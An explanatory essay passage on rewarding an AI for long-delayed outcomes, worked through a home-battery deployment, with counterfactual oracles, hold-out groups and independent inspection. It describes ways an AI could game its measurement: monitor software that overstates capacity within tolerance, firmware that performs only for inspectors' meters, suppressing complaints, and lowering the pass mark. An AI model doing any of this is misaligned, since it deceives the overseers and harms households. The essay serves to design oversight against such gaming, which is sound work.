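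### Answers that nobody reads

An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can still change the world through its answers. If it predicts that a company will do well, investors may make the prediction come true. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle" that earns no extra reward by influencing its readers.

Occasionally, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automated scorer waits for the real result and gives the oracle this reward:

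−(result − answer)²

The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and then people read its answer. Only unread answers can affect its score, so its best strategy is to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

A test of the counterfactual oracle used a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Once people read a forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have earned 6, publishing a forecast of 6 would change its profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A published forecast of 10.5 would come true, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so an oracle scored on published answers could get a perfect score by inflating its forecast. The counterfactual oracle learned to answer 6. Its error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed inaccurate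 because publishing them changed the profits.

This method doesn't carry over directly to a battery designer. A company's profits can be measured whether or not anyone reads the forecast, but if nobody reads a battery design, nobody builds it and there is no performance to score. If someone builds it, they have acted on the AI's answer, which the method was meant to avoid. Armstrong and O'Rourke note a similar limit in medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the AI's answer stays hidden.

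The housing company could use a counterfactual oracle to forecast how other people's designs will perform. If 5% of the forecasts stayed hidden and only those were scored, the company would have to request forecasts for 1,000 designs to get 50 scores. It would also have to install those 50 designs without seeing their forecasts, and wait until 2032 to score them. It couldn't ask a second oracle whenever the first one's answer stayed hidden, because the first might then base its forecast on people reading the second's answer.

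*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the model the AI uses for planning. The AI chooses its answer as though nobody will read it, so people don't have to hide any real answers. But this provides no evidence about batteries that haven't been built.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", is easier to adapt to new technology. It can only choose from a list of answers that people consider safe. In one of their examples, the oracle chooses a research project to fund. The funder pays for both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random from the list, then rewards the oracle by how much better its choice turns out.

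The housing company could similarly let the AI choose one of eight designs that its engineers have vetted. It would install both the AI's choice and a random alternative, then base the reward on the difference between the two in 2032. The AI could not supply software, a manual or sales advice, which would remove most ways of shaping the outcome. Installers should not know which design the AI chose, since they might take more care with it. The main drawback is that the AI could no longer invent a battery.

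### Late outcomes as a check

The company could also make the AI's reward final at delivery and count the batteries in 2032 only to see whether its methods work. If the batteries failed, engineers could improve the acceptance tests or stop using the AI, but they would not train it on the failures.

Ngo and Paul Christiano have debated how much such a check would reveal. Ngo distinguishes measurements that are practical to use in training from more demanding ones for judging a system after deployment. Developers may need thousands of scores for training, but they can study a single deployed system for years. Ngo argues that an AI that has never trained on the later evaluation has had little opportunity to learn how to game it. Good results would therefore be encouraging, in Ngo's view, because few bad motives would lead an AI to do well both in training and on such a different evaluation.

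Christiano replies that some bad motives would do well on both the early and late evaluations. An AI trained to follow instructions might instead learn to do whatever people will rate highly. That motive would produce good-looking results after five years as well as after five minutes. Developers therefore couldn't use the late evaluation to find out which training methods produce the motive they want.

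Suppose the housing company thinks the AI is equally likely to want to make good batteries, to impress the overseer at delivery, or to look good whenever anybody judges it. Suppose also, for illustration, that the chances of a good count in 2032 under these motives are 90%, 30% and 90% respectively. After a good count, the probabilities of the three motives become about 43%, 14% and 43%. It is now less likely that the AI only wanted to impress people at delivery, as Ngo would expect. But the company still has no evidence about whether the AI wants good batteries or good-looking results, which is Christiano's point.

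They also disagree about whether the late evaluation would stay separate from training. Christiano expects developers to look for training methods that do well on it, and thinks they could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans to train on. He thinks an AI that can already handle tasks lasting from a second to a month doesn't need to improve much more to handle two-year tasks. Ngo replies that trial and error over a year or more is too slow to shape an AI much, and that most improvement comes from deliberate design and experiments lasting days or weeks.

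Ngo's argument about slow selection is strong for a five-year battery. Choosing the best of ten AI systems in 2032 provides at most 3.3 bits of information, less than the answers to four yes-or-no questions, while ordinary training makes thousands of adjustments. Krueger and colleagues' experiments are still a warning that selection can favour unwanted influence, so the company should not renew contracts automatically based on the count.

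Christiano's main objection applies even without selection, because an AI could bring the wrong motive from its earlier training. Ngo thinks such a motive is less natural than following instructions, since an AI early in training sees the instructions but may have no concept of a reward. Ngo calls his intuitions on this fuzzy. Christiano thinks models already respond to quirks in how people rate them, but he puts the chance that developers could get an AI to generalise well, if they really tried, between 25% and 75%.

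A count that the AI could not influence would at least show whether the batteries were good, regardless of the AI's goals.

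## Measuring the outcome and choosing a scheme

The housing company can reward the AI for the 2032 count or only learn from it, but either way the count has to match what actually happened to the batteries. Governments and charities that pay clinics, contractors or councils for results also need accurate counts. Auditors and researchers have measured how far reported results in these schemes differ from the real ones.

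### Settling the count in 2027

The company should define a healthy battery before it installs the first one. For example, a battery could count as healthy if it delivers eight kilowatt-hours in one full discharge, measured by an inspector's own meter in a room between 20 and 25 °C, within a month of its fifth anniversary. Cold cells deliver less energy, so without the temperature range, whoever chose the day of the visit could change the result.

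The company also has to define the exclusions. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1764* (2026), authorities must check the durability of car batteries on "properly maintained and used" vehicles. This limit is sensible, but someone has to decide what counts as proper use. The housing company could exclude only units damaged by a flood, an outside fire or a drill, and have an assessor rule on each case without knowing the unit's capacity.

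Every other unit should stay in the count, including those that owners return or the manufacturer replaces. ITP Renewables' *Lithium-ion Battery Testing* (2022) describes six years of independent tests on 26 home and small commercial batteries in Australia. Some manufacturers withdrew their products partway through because they were unhappy with the testing. Their objection may have been fair, since the tests worked the batteries harder than most homes would, but counting only the remaining products could make the technology look more reliable than it was. Suppose 720 of 800 home batteries are healthy, which is 90%. Removing 50 of the failures from the count raises the result to 720 out of 750, or 96%.

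A fixed set of rules can still give a misleading total. GAO's *Energy Savings*, a 2015 report by auditors who work for the US Congress, examined contracts in which companies install energy-saving equipment in federal buildings and guarantee the savings. In 14 of 20 projects, the contractors reported some savings that had not happened. The contracts generally allowed them to count savings that were lost because an agency ran the equipment for fewer hours than planned or closed the building. GAO warns that its 20 projects do not represent all such contracts.

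This is a reasonable way to pay a contractor who doesn't control the building, and would be a reasonable way to score an AI that doesn't control the homes. But the company also needs to know how many households have a working battery, so it should publish both the score after exclusions and the share of all 1,000 units that still work.

### Who takes the readings

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this system for a random half of 473 plants. For those plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, and in the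 second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut false reports by 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. The regulator introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

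The housing company could adopt all of these measures by paying inspectors from a fund that neither the manufacturer nor the AI's developer controls, assigning them homes at random, and sending a second inspector to one home in five.

Inspecting every home is expensive, so the company may prefer to collect readings from the batteries' own monitors. The United Nations rule on car batteries allows this, but only after testers check the monitors in a laboratory on three to sixteen cars of each type. If the monitors are accurate enough, the authorities collect readings remotely from a larger sample, and at least 90% of the readings must be above the minimum.

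The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried the laboratory check on an electric car that was nearly seven years old. *Experimental Application of the Global Technical Regulation on In-Vehicle Battery Durability* (2023) reports that the car's own system estimated its remaining capacity at 78%, while the laboratory measured 73.4%. The car predated the rule, so its system did not have to meet the standard, but three cars with this error would have passed because the tolerance is five percentage points.

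An error of that size would make a home battery that holds 7.6 kilowatt-hours read just above eight. If the AI wrote the monitoring software and knew the tolerance, it could overstate every unit's capacity by slightly less than the inspectors allow. The company should therefore correct the fleet's readings for the average error that inspectors find, even when the monitors pass inspection.

Software can also change what an outside meter measures. During the Australian tests, a firmware update seemed to increase the energy that one battery delivered, and therefore its estimated health. ITP Renewables does not suggest cheating, and the update may have given the owner more usable energy. But the housing company should log updates and measure some units before and after each one. It should also compare the energy a battery delivers during inspections with what it delivers on ordinary evenings,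 and count the battery as failed if it delivers eight kilowatt-hours only for inspectors.

### Complete records of doubtful results

A complete record can still be unreliable evidence of what happened. A programme in Zimbabwe paid a health organisation and its staff for each male circumcision they performed, because the operation lowers men's risk of catching HIV. *A results to action framework for community verification* (Gorman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of checking the results. Verifiers first looked at 36,877 clinic records and found that 94% were sufficiently complete. They then tried to interview 3,676 of the patients.

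Verifiers reached only 55% of the sampled patients, and 17% of those they reached gave answers that did not plausibly match the record. The interviews confirmed 45% of the sampled operations. If every patient they missed had really had the operation, the true share of genuine operations would be about 91%. Some patients admitted giving false contact details for privacy, but most verifiers also suspected staff of inventing data, and three had seen nurses filling in records when no patients were there.

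Clinics with good paperwork did no better in the interviews than clinics with bad paperwork, so a programme could not have used paperwork alone to decide which clinics to investigate.

The housing company should also expect some missing data. If inspectors get into 150 of 200 homes and find 140 healthy batteries, the share for all 200 homes could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. The 93% rate among inspected homes may be too high an estimate, because owners of failed batteries may be more likely to have thrown them away. The company should therefore report the full range and set aside money in 2027 for repeat visits.

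Gorman, Arce and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results*, looked for patterns in the failed checks. The programme paid more for patients aged 15 to 29, and their records had 2.2 times the odds of failing the interview check compared with those of younger patients. This suggests that staff invented more results where the pay was higher, although stigma might also have made these patients more likely to give false information. In-person interviews uncovered more problems than telephone calls. The odds of a failed check were about 60% lower in a district's second round of checks, possibly because staff had learned that their records were being checked.

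Checking helps only if somebody uses the results. *Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing* (Antony, Bertone and Barthes, 2017) examines a similar programme in Benin. The gap between the services clinics declared and those verifiers could confirm averaged 4% for one service and 51% for another, but nobody systematically analysed the data from checks with patients. *Counter-verification in performance-based financing* reports that when independent teams in Côte d'Ivoire repeated the first verifiers' work, their figures differed by 6.1% to 22.5% on average, depending on what they were checking. The housing company should decide in advance what size of discrepancy will trigger an investigation and who will carry it out.

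### Homes that the AI cannot reach

Accurate readings would show that the batteries lasted, but not why. England's Troubled Families programme paid councils for improving the lives of families with problems such as crime, truancy and unemployment. According to official figures, councils had "turned around" 99% of the families, but an independent evaluation found no consistent evidence of any significant effect. Community Care's *Troubled Families scheme ‘had no significant impact’* (2016) reports the evaluators' criticism that councils could get paid for the normal ups and downs of family life. Families who join a programme at their worst moment will often improve without it. According to Civil Service World's *Troubled Families*, the evaluators found only a "limited mechanism" to prevent such payments.

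To find out what the programme did, the government needed similar families who were not in it. The housing company needs something similar to find out what the AI's influence did, namely a hold-out group, a randomly chosen part of the deployment whose conditions and records the AI cannot affect. The homes in this group have the same battery as everyone else. (To learn whether the new battery is better than an old model, the company would also need some homes with the old model.)

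The company first settles the list of 1,000 homes. If 600 are in mild towns and 400 in hot ones, it randomly picks 120 of the mild-town homes and 80 of the hot-town homes, so that the group has the same mix of climates as the full list. These 200 households get a manual written by the company's engineers, and people rather than the AI answer their questions. Independent inspectors take the readings. The other 800 get the AI's manual, advice and monitoring.

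The company has to block the AI's access to the owners of the 200 homes it doesn't look after, their batteries and their records. Keeping the list secret isn't enough, because an AI that looks after the other 800 can work out which homes are missing. The company should still pass on any safety warning the AI gives, even if this slightly weakens the comparison.

If the company does want to reward the late outcome, it should count only the 200 held-out homes. Misleading the other 800 owners would then not increase the AI's reward. The score would be less precise, because a result of 90% from 200 homes has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

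### Is the gap larger than luck?

In 2032 the company compares the share of healthy units in the two groups. Even if the AI had no influence, the shares would differ somewhat by chance. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are:

standard error = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of healthy units, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of homes. Suppose the records show 90% healthy in the 200 held-out homes and 96% in the other 800 (these figures are illustrative). The standard error is

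√(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.96 × 0.04/800) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. The gap of six points is about 2.7 standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large in either direction less than 1% of the time. The company should investigate.

If the second figure is 92% instead of 96%, the standard error is about 2.3 points and the gap is 0.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about two times in five, so the gap proves nothing against the AI. It doesn't clear the AI either, because the true gap could plausibly be as large as about 6.6 points. For a two-point gap to reach two standard errors, the company would need about 5,400 batteries, with a fifth of them held out.

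These calculations treat every home as independent. If the AI advises one owner and the neighbours hear about it, its advice will also affect some held-out homes and shrink the gap. The company could prevent this by holding out whole towns, but batteries in the same town go through the same summers, so each extra home there adds less information. With 50 towns of 20 homes and a modest correlation of 0.05 between homes in the same town, the standard error rises by about 40% and the six-point gap falls to 1.9 standard errors.

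### What else could cause a gap

A gap of 2.7 standard errors shows that something differed between the groups, but shaping is only one possible cause. The AI may have helped honestly, for example by telling an owner that a battery's air vent was blocked. The company's staff may have looked after the held-out homes badly. An installer may have ignored the lottery and put held-out units wherever was convenient. The groups may also have been measured differently, one by inspectors and the other by the batteries' own monitors.

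To narrow this down, inspectors can visit 200 of the other 800 homes, chosen at random, and use the same meter and exclusions as in the held-out group. If about 180 of these batteries are healthy, the true share is close to 90% and the record is wrong. The monitors may read too high, or 50 failures may be missing from the count, as in the calculation above.

If about 192 are healthy, the AI's homes really do have better batteries. The company should then check how hot the units got and how much electricity they supplied. Cooler units that supplied just as much electricity would suggest that the AI gave good advice. If the units lasted because owners had stopped using them every evening, that would suggest the AI had protected its score by leaving owners with less use of their batteries.

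A hold-out group can't detect influence that reaches both groups equally. Both groups will look healthy if the battery's software recognises an inspector's meter and releases hidden capacity, or if the AI persuades the company to lower the pass mark.

### Warning signs before the count

The company can spot a problem before 2032 by tracking how many units staff exclude. Some increase is natural, because older batteries have had more time to suffer accidents. But if exclusions rise from 1% to 6% among the AI's homes and stay at 1% among the held-out homes, somebody should reopen the cases. A rise that comes mostly from failed batteries is especially suspicious.

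Later batches may also go to easier sites. If 40% of the first homes were in hot towns and only 15% of the next batch are, the fleet's average will improve with no change to the cells. Demand might have shifted on its own, so the company should find out who advised the buyers and what advice they gave.

Complaints are easier to suppress than returns. If complaints fall from 60 a year to 20 while owners keep sending back 25 batteries a year, the AI may be talking people out of complaining. A better helpline could produce the same figures by solving minor problems, so someone other than the AI should phone a random sample of owners to find out which happened. A lack of complaints is also weak evidence that the batteries work, because owners may not notice faults. ITP Renewables often noticed faults before the manufacturers did, and thought that problems in ordinary homes could go unnoticed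 for long periods.

The distribution of readings can also suggest that some are false. In Gujarat, the false readings clustered just below the pollution limit. If many batteries measured 8.1 kilowatt-hours and hardly any measured 7.9, that would be a reason to test them again with another meter.

A record that depends on the AI's own reports is a warning sign the company can spot before it installs anything. American agencies have repeatedly accepted records that depended on contractors' own reports. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* summarises an audit of seven federal energy-saving projects. Two had not saved enough to cover the payments to their contractors, but the agency kept paying in full. It had not witnessed the contractors' measurements and relied on the contractors to monitor themselves. The Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general (VA OIG) found that nobody had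 independently reviewed the contractor's starting figures or savings estimates at any of four medical facilities.

Starting figures matter for batteries as well. If the AI's software records a new ten-kilowatt-hour unit as nine, the unit will still appear to have 80% of its capacity when it holds only 7.2 kilowatt-hours. The company avoids this problem by using a fixed mark of eight kilowatt-hours.

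### Choosing when to give the reward

Good measurement makes a late reward safer, but the company may still be better off without one. It can decide by working through four questions:

1. How soon does the outcome show? If it takes weeks, developers will probably still be training the same model and can run many rounds. If it takes years, a late reward teaches the AI little, and the result is more useful for improving the tests.
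2. How bad is a failure, and can anybody reverse it? If users can return to the old product at little cost, the company can afford to learn from failures. If people could die, it must find the dangerous designs before deployment, and it should not wait for deaths to provide the reward.
3. How well do the early tests predict performance in use? The company can look at earlier designs that passed and count how many succeeded. It should trust the answer less if an AI has since trained against those tests. When the tests predict well, a late reward has little to add.
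4. What means of influence does the AI keep after delivery? The company should list every channel, including software updates, advice, customer service and access to the records, and close those it can. If the AI can still affect the homes or records that determine its score, the company should not reward the outcome.

A late reward is worth using only if results come quickly, failures are mild, tests miss something important and the AI cannot tamper with the measurement. Otherwise the reward should become final at delivery, and the company should use the later outcome only as a check. This rule is deliberately cautious. It gives up some of what could be learned from deployment, but engineers can recover part of that by turning each failure in the field into a new acceptance test.

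The rule gives different results for a software library (code that other programs use), the home battery and a bridge:

| | Software library | Home battery | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the outcome shows | Within weeks | After five years | Perhaps not for decades |
| Cost of failure | Usually small and reversible | Replacement of the unit, or a fire | Deaths |
| Early tests | Good for function, weaker for ease of repair | Useful, but dependent on assumptions about ageing | Strong for known loads, weaker for slow damage |
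| Influence after delivery | None during an eight-week trial | None over the held-out homes | None |
| Reward at delivery | Hidden tests and a blind review by maintainers | Ageing tests and an approval reward | Independent calculations, load tests and an approval reward |
| Later reward | A deduction for faults found in the trial | None | None |
| Check only | Popularity, and repair costs after a year | Capacity, exclusions and complaints | Cracks, corrosion and movement |

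### Software with an eight-week trial

Hidden tests can immediately score how well the library works. The blind review is meant to catch code that passes these tests but maintainers would reject, as in METR's comparison. Reviewers should not know which AI or person wrote the code.

The later reward is worthwhile because ordinary use exposes combinations of programs that no tester thought of, and eight weeks is short enough for training. The company could install the library in 30 projects chosen at random and deduct points for each serious fault. Faults appear sooner in busy projects, so the AI must not choose where its code is installed. It also must not answer users, edit the projects or sort the fault reports during the trial. The score becomes final after eight weeks, which limits how far ahead training can encourage the AI to plan.

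The company should use the library's popularity only as a check, because an AI rewarded for downloads could gain by advertising the library or making it hard to remove. Repair costs after a year are more informative, but by then they also depend on many decisions by other people. Security flaws that expose private data are rare, and the exposure can't be undone, so the company should look for such flaws before release.

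### A battery that gets its final score at delivery

The battery's ageing test should run at more than one temperature, because this would have caught design B. The approval reward covers what the laboratory can't measure, with separate reviewers for the chemistry, the software and the manual.

The battery fails the first question, so the AI gets no later reward. The company gives up a small training benefit and avoids five years in which the AI could gain by shaping the outcome.

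The company should still measure the held-out units every year. If they lose capacity faster than the tests predicted, it can stop selling the design, repair the test and replace the failed units under warranty. Households then don't bear the whole cost of the company's decision to make the AI's score final. Fires are too serious and too rare for this approach, so the overheating test at delivery has to screen for fire risk.

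### A bridge that must not fail

For the bridge, engineers should check the AI's calculations with software it did not write, load the structure beyond normal traffic and test a model of it in simulated earthquakes. An approval reward can cover the choice of materials and whether inspectors can reach every important joint. Engineers who did not work with the AI should be able to reject the design, however high its score.

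Rewarding the AI later if the bridge stays up would teach it almost nothing because, as the earlier calculation showed, even a dangerous design would usually earn the reward. Cracks are more common than collapses, so they would give the AI more to learn from. But rewarding it for a low number of recorded cracks would favour designs that crack where inspectors can't see, and those hidden cracks could bring the bridge down.

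Inspectors should therefore look for cracks, corrosion and unexpected movement throughout the bridge's life, using sensors that the AI neither chose nor programmed. If they find a dangerous crack, engineers should close the bridge and inspect every other bridge built to the same design.
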